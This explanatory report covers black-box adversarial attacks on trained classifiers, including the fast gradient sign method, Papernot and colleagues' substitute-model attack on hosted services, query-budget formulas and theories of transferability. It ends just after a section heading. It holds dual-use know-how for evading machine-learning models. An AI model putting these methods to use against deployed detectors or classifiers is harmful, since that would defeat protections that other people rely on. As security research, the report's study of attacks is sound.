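# Black-box attacks on trained AI models, and why secrecy gives limited protection

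## What is an adversarial example, and what does an attacker need to know to make one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same. A neural network classifies one as a stop sign, but it classifies the other, which contains a precise pattern of small changes, as a yield sign. Researchers have made comparable inputs from text, sound, video and computer files. They call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning.

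An attacker who has a copy of the model can directly calculate how to alter an input to fool it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the model's design nor its parameters, and has to work from its task, inputs and outputs. The more such an attacker can achieve, the less protection an owner gets from keeping the model secret.

### A trained classifier as a function

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. A classifier for these images is a function that takes 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel, and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Its label for the image is the digit with the highest probability.

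The function also contains parameters, usually written θ, which set how strongly each number counts at each stage of the calculation. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts θ to reduce the error on a large set of labelled examples. After training, θ stays fixed, so an input that fools the model will normally keep fooling it until the owner retrains or replaces the model.

Every possible image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundary. An adversarial example lies on the wrong side of that boundary but close to an image that the model classifies correctly. To make one, the attacker needs a direction in which the boundary is near, and the gradient supplies it. The gradient with respect to the input is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each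 giving the rate at which the model's output or error changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses the same mathematics as the training algorithm, but changes the image while holding θ fixed, instead of the reverse.

This report covers evasion attacks, which target a finished model at the deployment stage, when the attacker can change only its inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from poisoning attacks, which happen at the training stage, when the attacker controls part of the data, the labels, the code or the parameters.

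The attacker's change to the input is called the perturbation. Anyone can change a model's answer by replacing the whole picture, so researchers set a budget, ε, which is usually the largest change allowed to any one component of the input. Other conventions limit the total change or the number of components that change. The online introductory chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes attacks that alter a single pixel, as well as attacks without a small budget, which use printed stickers to cover part of the scene with a conspicuous pattern.

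Attacks also differ in which errors count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, which for a picture of a 3 means any of the nine other digits. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as 7. With only two classes, such as malicious and harmless, the distinction disappears. Some work uses these terms differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reserves "targeted" for attacks that single out particular samples or users, and calls an error "specific" if the attacker needs a chosen wrong label and "generic" if any wrong label will do.

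### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a way to make adversarial examples with a single gradient calculation:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and J is the model's error on that input. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to the input. The sign function turns every positive number into +1 and every negative number into −1. The attacker works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the error, then moves the pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the error. Only the signs of the gradient are needed, because the budget lets each pixel move by ε regardless of the others, so even a pixel with a slight effect should move the full distance.

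A linear model shows why small changes are enough. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total score is above or below zero. The gradient of this score is simply the list of weights. Suppose that there are 784 inputs, that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that ε = 0.1. To push the score down, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from each input with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to each input with a negative one. Every input now lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and together they lower it by

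0.1 × 784 × 0.01 = 0.784,

though no input has changed by more than 0.1. An image that scored +0.5 before now scores −0.284, and its class has changed.

Random changes of the same size have very little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.1, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift in the score is 0.1 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.028, one twenty-eighth of the shift from the directed change. This is why a model can work well on inputs with ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

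In general, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score moves by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of the same size, an ε of 0.001 would move the score by about 1.5. These figures are upper limits, because weights tend to be smaller where there are more inputs, and a pixel that is already fully black or white can change in only one direction.

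Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several models. The simplest, a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, went from an error rate of 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout neural network classifying all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, so the changes are visible, but MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily. For photographs, ε can be far smaller. The classification of one photograph by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed at ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

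The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a software toolkit for such attacks, points out that a larger ε fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to detect. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that later researchers extended the method to iterative and targeted versions. An iterative attack takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. A targeted attack measures the error against the label the attacker wants and changes the pixels to reduce that error.

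It is less certain that the linear example also explains why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because engineers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around a given input and found it false. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. The attack still works as long as the error keeps rising along the chosen direction, even if it does not rise linearly.

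### How much the attacker knows

The formula contains θ, so an attacker needs the target model's parameters to apply it. The attacker may have stolen them, or the model's maker may have published them. An attack that uses this highest level of knowledge is called a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such knowledge is a very strong assumption, but they justify studying these attacks as a test against the worst case.

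An attacker with less access can only query the model, that is, send it inputs and observe the outputs, but still receives the full scores. If making one pixel slightly brighter lowers the probability of "3" from 0.91 to 0.90, the attacker has roughly measured one component of the gradient without seeing the parameters θ.

Many systems return only a label, so the probability of "3" could fall from 0.91 to 0.52 without the attacker seeing any change. Papernot and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, since outsiders have access to labels more often than to probabilities. They also consider the attacker's position weaker in this case, because labels carry less information about what the model has learned.

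An attacker who cannot send queries to a model can still benefit from knowing what it is for. Biggio and Roli point out that someone who knows that a network distinguishes between kinds of animals also knows that its makers trained it on pictures of animals. The attacker can collect similar pictures, train a substitute model on them and craft inputs that fool the substitute. Those inputs may also fool the original model, which is called transfer.

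At the lowest level, the attacker is unsure what the model's input consists of. This problem rarely arises with image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels, but it does with malware detectors, because some examine the code in a program's file while others run the program and record its behaviour. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who inserts code that never runs, which has no effect on a detector that looks only at behaviour. The attacker must therefore know, or find out, at least which kind of features the system uses. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) states that an attack would be impossible with no knowledge of the features, exact or approximate, and no knowledge of how to change them. Its proposed attack does not require the model's parameters, but the attacker must know how the target represents its inputs and at least the average value of each feature in the target's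 dataset.

Published experiments seldom test an attacker who has to guess which features a model uses. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists partial knowledge of the features as a possible assumption, but notes that researchers often assume an adversary who knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. Results obtained under that stronger assumption are little evidence of how well an attacker would do without this knowledge of the features.

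These five levels are a simplification. A real attacker may have the design without the parameters, or the training data without the design. *SoK* (2024), a framework for describing what adversaries know, also includes computing resources, source code and training settings. Papers also use the labels inconsistently. In *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows nothing about the model and can only query it, while *Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses the same term for an attacker who has all the parameters but does not know that a defence is in place. Vassilev and colleagues use "black-box" for minimal or no knowledge, possibly with query access, and "gray-box" for anything between that and full knowledge. Here a black-box attack is any attack made without the target's design or parameters, with or without queries. A claimed black-box result is hard to interpret without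 knowing what else the attacker had.

### How researchers found the weakness

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. For some years, researchers could still hope that more complex models would be harder to fool.

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, from work dating to 2013) also used gradients to attack such models. Its main test was on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the researchers allowed the attacker only to add keywords and set the budget as the number added. Between 5 and 10 additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. Neural networks at first appeared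 much more robust because their gradient was close to zero for many malicious files, which stalled the search. The search could proceed when the researchers added a term that drew the file towards known harmless ones.

The attack was also tested without a copy of the detector. The attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier, but had to train a substitute on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target. Without the added term, evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. In the main experiment the target model labelled those 100 files, but the true labels gave similar results, so the attacker could have trained the substitute without querying the target.

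Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they studied image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of their choice. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, all the altered images were classified as "ostrich". On MNIST, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

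Szegedy and colleagues then gave the same altered images to other networks. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks separately on each. Images that always fooled the network they were crafted for also fooled a network with a different layout, trained on the same half, 26.2% of the time. They fooled a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, a weak effect but more than double the 2.4% error rate caused by random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time. The flaw therefore could not be just an accident of one training run.

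A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published a method that replaced this slow search with one gradient calculation, so adversarial examples could be produced quickly and in large numbers. The method still required the parameters of some model. Papernot and colleagues reviewed the attacks on neural networks up to that point and observed that all of them relied on either detailed knowledge of the target or a separately collected training set, so only insiders and attackers with considerable resources could use them. It was still unclear whether an outsider who had neither, and could only send inputs to someone else's model and read the labels it returned, could also exploit the weakness.

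## How did Papernot and colleagues fool models they could not see?

Papernot and colleagues trained their own model to imitate the target, used that model's gradients to alter images, and sent the altered images to the target. Their paper appeared online in 2016 and at ASIA CCS, a computer-security conference, in April 2017. In their experiments, the attacker sees only the labels the target returns, but still has to know what kind of input the target takes and what kind of answer it gives.

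### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker with unlimited queries could copy the target by asking for its label on every possible input. But an image of 784 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Papernot and colleagues tried querying the target with random noise, but the resulting substitutes failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the target normally receives.

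Their solution was to start from a few realistic inputs and add to them in a directed way:

1. The attacker collects a small set of seed inputs, for example ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses a design for the substitute that suits the task. For images this is usually a convolutional network, whose early layers look for the same small patterns at every position in the picture.
3. The attacker sends each input to the target and records the label.
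4. The attacker trains the substitute on these inputs and labels.
5. The attacker makes one new input from each existing one by moving it in the direction in which the substitute's output changes most, then returns to step 3 with the larger set.

After a few rounds, the attacker stops querying and applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute, whose parameters are all available. Any other white-box method would also work.

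Papernot and colleagues call step 5 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is a table that lists, for each class, how fast the substitute's probability for that class changes with each pixel. The attacker needs only the row for the label that the target gave:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x)), where c = O(x)

Here x is an input already in the set, O(x) is the target's label for it, and F_c(x) is the probability that the substitute gives to that label. The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments. If S(ρ) is the set after ρ rounds, the next set contains all the old inputs and one new input for each of them:

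S(ρ + 1) = S(ρ) ∪ {x′ : x ∈ S(ρ)}

Suppose that an image has only three pixels, with values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and that the target labels it "3". In the substitute, the probability of "3" rises with the first and third pixels and falls with the second. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises this probability, which gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. The substitute should rate this new image as more likely to be a 3. The attacker then sends it to the target. If the target also labels it "3", the substitute has another example of where that label applies. If the target labels it "8", the substitute was wrong about this region, and the next round of training will correct it.

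The formula closely resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker uses it to choose inputs whose labels are most likely to show where the target's decision boundary lies. The new inputs do not have to fool the target, because the attacker queries it only to learn what label it gives each one.

### How the number of queries grows

Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. The attacker needs to query each input only once, so this is also the total number of queries. Starting with 100 seeds, six rounds take 6,400 queries, about an eighth of the 50,000 images on which the main target was trained. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. The total matters because hosted services may charge for queries or limit them, and a large number may attract attention.

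To slow the growth, Papernot and colleagues ran the first σ rounds normally and then, in each later round, drew κ inputs at random from the set and extended only those. This technique is called reservoir sampling. The total becomes

n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ).

An attacker who starts with 100 seeds, runs three normal rounds and then adds 400 inputs in each later round makes 100 × 8 + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries over ten rounds, instead of 102,400. Six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

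The second refinement is to reverse the sign of λ every few rounds, which moves new inputs towards regions where the substitute is less sure of the label. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past the permitted range, and the values then have to be cut off at the limit. After nine rounds without either refinement, a substitute network gave the same label as a target network on 78.01% of test images. Reversing the sign raised the figure to 89.28%, while using both reversal and sampling gave 82.90%.

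The attack needs relatively few queries because the substitute does not have to reproduce the target's parameters. Papernot and colleagues compare it with an earlier attack that used 108,200 label queries to try to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. They trained substitutes with over 100,000 parameters on 2,000 queries, but these only approximated the target's behaviour.

### Tests on hosted and local models

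The main target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks automatically on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded the 50,000 MNIST training images, and 36 hours later they had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not choose or inspect its design, training algorithm or parameters.

They ran the attack with two sets of seeds. The first was 150 images from the MNIST test set, which MetaMind had not used for training. The second was 100 digits they wrote themselves on a laptop trackpad, in case the attack worked with the first set only because MNIST's test and training images are similar. The substitutes were still mediocre digit classifiers after six rounds. Their accuracy rose from 24.86% to 81.20% with the test-set seeds and from 18.70% to 67.00% with the handwritten seeds.

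The researchers then altered all 10,000 MNIST test images, using the substitutes' gradients and ε = 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images crafted on the first substitute and 78.72% of those crafted on the second. The second substitute was less accurate but almost as useful. An attacker can use a poor classifier as long as its output rises and falls with roughly the same changes to an image as the target's output does. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute's gradients were correlated with the target's.

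These attacks were untargeted, and the attacker had little control over which wrong label the model assigned. As ε grew, MetaMind's model increasingly classified the altered images as 4s or 8s. At ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s.

To test the attack on a different kind of image, the researchers trained their own target on German traffic signs. The images were in colour, measured 32 by 32 pixels and fell into 43 classes, so each input had 3,072 components instead of 784. The researchers used 500 or 1,000 seeds, which by the doubling formula means 32,000 or 64,000 queries after six rounds. At ε = 0.3, the transfer rate ranged from 64.24% to 69.03% across three substitutes. The substitute trained from 500 seeds was the least accurate, at 60.12% against 71.42% for the others, but its images transferred at least as well.

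Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. These classifiers were about 92% accurate. As the substitute, they used either a neural network or logistic regression, a much simpler model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class. All the attacks started from 100 seeds and used ε = 0.3. The 2,000-query attacks used both refinements.

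| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The 96.19% is the most striking figure in the paper, but Amazon's model was an easy target. According to Amazon's documentation, its service trained a logistic regression model, so the attacker's simple substitute was the same type of model. Linear models like these are also especially vulnerable to this kind of attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with their classifier of 3s and 7s. The 88.94% against Google is better evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the target, because the researchers could not find out what kind of model Google used.

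The target does not need to have gradients, because the attacker calculates them only on the substitute. Papernot and colleagues also trained substitutes for local decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines. After ten rounds, the substitutes for most of these targets agreed with them on 77% to 83% of test images. Decision trees were harder to imitate, perhaps because their output changes in jumps. These figures measure agreement on ordinary images, which the MetaMind and traffic-sign results show is a poor guide to the transfer rate.

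### How much the substitute's design mattered

An attacker who does not know the target's design has to guess one for the substitute. To test how a wrong guess affects the attack, Papernot and colleagues attacked a local digit classifier at ε = 0.4 using nine different substitutes, each trained for six rounds from 150 seeds.

One substitute had the same design as the target, and 75.74% of its images transferred. Five others were convolutional networks with different numbers and sizes of layers, and their rates were between 61.17% and 65.95%. Replacing one common type of artificial neuron with another made almost no difference. The three substitutes without convolutional layers did worse, at 43.48%, 47.03% and 54.45%.

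Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of the design as limited, which is fair if the attacker at least picks the right family of models. Knowing the exact design gave an advantage of about ten percentage points over the best of the other convolutional networks, while leaving out convolution lowered the result by about fifteen points on average. An attacker on an image classifier in 2016 was unlikely to leave it out, since convolutional networks were the standard choice. The right family would be harder to guess for data with no standard design, a case the paper does not test.

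Once the substitute's accuracy had levelled off, further training improved transfer by only 3% to 9% for ε up to 0.3 and reduced it very slightly for larger values. Tripling the step size λ to 0.3 hardly changed the substitute's accuracy, but it cut the transfer rate at ε = 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%.

The researchers also tried a different crafting method, which changes a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel a little. It ranks pixels by how much changing them raises the probability of the wrong class while lowering the others, then alters the highest-ranked ones by the full brightness range. Altering 56 of the 784 pixels (7.14%) gave an average transfer rate of 14.70%, and altering 224 gave 55.53%. When the total change was about equal, the two methods transferred about equally well, so an attacker can choose whichever makes changes that are easier to hide.

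### What the large changes contributed

On a digit, an ε of 0.3 can reduce the difference between full ink and blank paper from 1 to 0.4. The attack depended heavily on changes this large. When the researchers attacked their own local digit classifier using a substitute with the same design, the transfer rate was only 22.35% at ε = 0.25, compared with 85.22% at ε = 0.5. The higher rate means little, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey.

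Changes this large might cause errors even if they were random, but Papernot and colleagues do not report how many. Bhagoji, He and colleagues measured this for two other digit classifiers, both 99.2% accurate, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. Random noise at ε = 0.3 fooled them only 8.5% and 7.8% of the time. Noise therefore cannot explain the attack's success against MetaMind.

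Bhagoji and colleagues also took the average image of each digit and shifted every test image towards the average of the most similar other digit. This needs some labelled images but no substitute, gradient or queries. At ε = 0.3 it fooled one network 44.8% of the time and the other 81.5%. Images crafted on a substitute with the fast gradient sign method fooled the first network 66.3% of the time, so on handwritten digits a crude method can achieve much of what the substitute achieves. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the same shift at ε = 8/255 succeeded less than 10% of the time and did worse than random noise.

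The targets' lower accuracy may also have helped the attacks. All three hosted classifiers made far more mistakes on unaltered digits than the networks of Bhagoji and colleagues did. The transfer rate is the share of altered images that the target gets wrong, so it appears to include some that the target would have got wrong anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google.

An independent repetition had a much lower success rate. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran the attack with publicly available code, 150 seeds and five rounds of augmentation. They gave the substitute the same design as the target and allowed a larger change, ε = 0.4, both of which should have made the attack easier. It fooled their digit classifier 40.6% of the time, about half the rate against MetaMind. When the attacker had to produce one chosen wrong digit, the attack succeeded 7.48% of the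 time, or 26.74% with a stronger crafting method. Chen and colleagues were presenting a rival attack and had little reason to tune this one, but their result still suggests that 84% is not a typical rate for digit classifiers.

Papernot and colleagues thought that people would hardly notice the changes at ε = 0.3, or would at least still recognise the images. The second claim is reasonable for digits, which stay readable. The researchers rescaled the traffic-sign images by their standard deviation before training, so ε = 0.3 probably does not mean 30% of the brightness range for those images. Changes of 30% of the brightness range make ordinary colour photographs unrecognisable. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) repeated the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by a defence that encodes pixel values differently. At ε = 64/255, or about 0.25, people could no longer recognise the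 images, and the attack still succeeded only 69% of the time.

None of the targets was a model that a company had built for its own use from its own data. Papernot and colleagues created every hosted model themselves by uploading a standard dataset. The attack did not use the uploaded images, and the test with trackpad digits showed that it did not depend on seeds from the same source. But the 10,000 images altered in the final step came from the MNIST test set, which closely matches the training images in size, position and style. The experiments still established that someone who sees only labels can fool a model of unknown design.

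### Substitutes for harder images

Extending the method to large photographs was difficult. ImageNet, the usual test, contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and a typical classifier for it takes 268,203 input values. Chen and colleagues called the substitute attack "hardly scalable" to such a model, arguing that the attacker would need a substitute of similar size and an enormous number of augmented images to train it. They reported no result for the substitute attack on ImageNet. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) estimated that a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier took on the order of millions of queries, whether the attacker trained a substitute or estimated the gradient pixel by pixel.

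On small images, more seeds can produce a much more accurate copy. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) started from 2,000 digits instead of 100 or 150 and, using 64,000 queries, produced a substitute that was about 96% accurate. The attacker needs 2,000 suitable images for this, and much of the later research has tried to copy models without any. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls copying a model without real data the most challenging case.

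Many of these methods train a second network, a generator, to invent inputs for the target to label. The generator starts by producing noise and improves only with the target's answers, so it needs many queries before its images become informative. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) claims to present the first attacks without real data that use fewer than 40,000 queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) presents a more stable way to train the generator, but acknowledges that its substitute remained less accurate than the target and that the method was not tested on ImageNet. More queries might close the gap, but that many would make the attack unprofitable and easy to notice.

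Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, avoided this slow start by using an existing generator. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, guided by a written description. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and generated 200,000 pictures for each dataset. They first trained the substitute on these pictures, using the class in each prompt as the label, which required no queries. They then sent some of the pictures to the target, once each, and adjusted the substitute to match the target's outputs.

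Most of the substitute's ability came from the generated pictures. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 80.6% before the first query and 81.51% after 5,000 queries that returned only labels, compared with 93.92% for the target. With 5,000 queries, the best earlier method without real data reached 12.57%, little better than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the substitute reached 69.97% after 1,000 queries, compared with 92.26% for the target. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, the substitute reached only 45.97% after 200,000 queries, compared with 64.55% for the target.

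Fooling the target took far more queries than copying it moderately well. Shi and colleagues allowed 150,000 queries for their attacks and set ε = 8/255, about a tenth of the ε used on MetaMind's digits. The paper's headline success rate on CIFAR-10, 98.68%, is for an attacker who saw the target's full scores. An attacker who saw only labels, as in Papernot and colleagues' experiments, succeeded 70.79% of the time. That attacker could force a chosen wrong label almost as often (70.72%) with a crafting method that took several small steps, but only 15.78% of the time with the single-step fast gradient sign method.

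Shi and colleagues ran the 2017 attack under the same conditions, and it fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier between 7.48% and 10.76% of the time, depending on the crafting method. Chen and colleagues had measured a 76.1% success rate on the same dataset, but at ε = 0.4, which is almost thirteen times the change and far more than enough to make photographs unrecognisable. Bhagoji and colleagues found that random noise at ε = 8/255 fooled two CIFAR-10 classifiers 17.1% and 19.4% of the time. Those were different networks, which already misclassified 5.6% and 7.6% of the unaltered images, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the original method may be no more effective than noise when the changes are small enough to go unnoticed in a photograph.

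The gain since 2017 is considerable, but Shi and colleagues tested their attacks only on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, from CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes. For the larger ImageNet pictures, they measured only the copy's accuracy. A more accurate copy is not always more useful to an attacker. As the copy learned from the generated pictures, its accuracy kept rising, but the success rate of images crafted on it peaked within the first five passes through the data and then declined.

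With this method, the attacker no longer needs seed images, but must know the names of the classes and have access to a generator that can draw them convincingly. That is easy for cats, trucks and churches, which appear in many public photographs. *DiMEx* (2026) also uses a diffusion model in place of real data. It searches the diffusion model's internal representation of images for inputs worth sending to the target, and assumes a budget typically below 100,000 queries. Like the attack on MetaMind, these methods need a target that will answer thousands of queries from a stranger.

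## Why does an input made for one model fool another?

An attacker who crafts inputs on a substitute model needs the target to make some of the same mistakes, even though the two models have different parameters. Szegedy and colleagues had found such shared mistakes among neural networks. Three of the researchers who attacked MetaMind then measured how well such inputs transfer to other kinds of model.

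### Transfer within and between families of models

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared five types of classifier on MNIST digits in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). Two of them, neural networks and logistic regression, have gradients. A linear support vector machine computes a weighted sum, like logistic regression, but is trained to place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A decision tree applies a series of tests to individual pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the training images most similar to it. The researchers also built an ensemble that gave the label most common among the other five models.

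They first looked at transfer within each family. They split the 50,000 training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each family on each set, 25 models in all. For each model, they altered the 10,000 test images to fool it, then tested the altered images on the other four models in its family. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 94% for every pair. For neural networks, the lowest rate was 49%. The other three families were harder to fool, but none was immune.

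To test transfer between families, the researchers trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images, then measured how often images crafted on each model fooled every model. Images crafted on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The tree was the easiest to fool, with rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on the source. The neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82%, the lowest the researchers reported, to 38.27%. The nearest-neighbour classifier was also hard to fool. Voting did not help the ensemble much, since images crafted on logistic regression fooled it 44.14% of the time.

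Some of these differences come from the size of the changes. The researchers set ε to 0.25 for the network and adjusted most of the other attacks to match, so that the total change averaged 11.5%. They could not adjust the decision tree attack, which made changes averaging only 1.05%, so low transfer rates for images crafted on the tree are weak evidence of how well the targets resist attack. The network's resistance also depends on ε, because transfer between digit networks rises steeply just above 0.25.

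Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Papernot and colleagues noted that images crafted on logistic regression fooled the other model families more often than images crafted on the neural network did, except when the target was itself a neural network. A model that produces transferable images is also not always good for copying another model. Images crafted on the support vector machine transferred well, but when the researchers trained support vector machines on a neural network's labels, the copies matched its labels on only 11.98% of test images, little better than guessing among ten digits.

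### Partial agreement between two linear models

In the earlier linear example, with 784 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the attacker lowered the score by 0.784. Suppose a second model also has weights of size 0.01, but their signs match the first model's on only a fraction a of the inputs. The attacker has never seen this second model and sends it the image made for the first.

Each input on which the signs match lowers the second model's score by 0.001, just as it did for the first. Each input on which they differ raises the score by 0.001. The total fall is therefore

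0.001 × 784 × [a − (1 − a)] = 0.784 × (2a − 1).

If the signs match on every input, the second model's score falls by 0.784. If they match on half, as they would by chance, the effects cancel and the score doesn't change. At a = 0.75, 588 inputs lower the score and 196 raise it, so it falls by 0.392. Below a = 0.5, the attack makes the second model more confident in the right answer.

A fall of 0.392 is enough to change the class of some images but not others. An image that scored +0.3 on the second model now scores −0.092 and changes class, while one that scored +0.5 falls to +0.108 and keeps its class. To fool the second model on the +0.5 image, the attacker would need the signs to match on about 82% of inputs, or a larger ε. Doubling ε to 0.2 restores the full fall of 0.784 even at a = 0.75. In a real model the weights differ in size, so agreement on the inputs with large weights matters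 most.

### A test for agreement between real networks

Papernot and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement between their substitutes and a target network that they had trained locally. For each digit image, they worked out the sign of the gradient at every pixel in both models. At a given pixel, let p be the share of images for which the substitute's sign is +1, q the same share for the target, and r the share for which both signs are +1. If the two models' signs were unrelated, r would be close to p × q. A chi-square score adds up the departures from this over all pixels, where N is the number of images:

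χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

Two sets of random signs scored 596, about what chance produces on a test with 729 degrees of freedom. The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, and the probability of such scores by chance was below 1 in 100,000. The signs matched most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and matched more as the substitute's training continued.

A score this high rules out chance, but the models may still agree only weakly, because the score grows with the number of images. Suppose N is 10,000 and every sign is +1 half the time. If r is 0.30 at every pixel instead of the 0.25 expected by chance, the score is 78,400, yet the two models agree on only 60% of the signs. In the linear example, 60% agreement moves the second model's score by 0.157, a fifth of the full shift.

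The test has other limits. Because the formula squares each departure, signs that are opposite more often than chance also raise the score. The scores also did not follow the transfer rates. The substitute with the target's own design had the lowest score, even though its images transferred best. The researchers also saw, in plots of the signs, that substitutes with lower transfer matched the target at fewer pixels. They concluded only that the correlation could explain transfer, and left a formal treatment to later work. Even a perfect measure of agreement would not explain why separately trained models agree.

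### Near-linear behaviour

*RobustBlack* (2024), a test of black-box attacks on defended models, lists at least eight theories of why attacks transfer from one model to another. The oldest extends the linear example. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are nearly linear and that models trained for the same task therefore learn similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool the others.

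Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested a version of this idea without using a model to craft the images. They calculated the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, then shifted each 3 and 7 in the direction from its own average towards the other. Each shift had a Euclidean length of 4, or about 0.14 per pixel if spread evenly. People could still read the digits, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

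| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

With two classes, random guessing would score about 50%, so one direction calculated from the data alone ruined the accuracy of three very different models. The researchers also proved that such a shift must fool a model some of the time if the model's final layer points roughly along the difference between the class averages and the earlier layers preserve that direction. The convolutional network, which held up best, did not meet the second condition. Convolutional networks were the usual choice for images, so this is a serious gap in the linear explanation.

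### Overlapping regions of error

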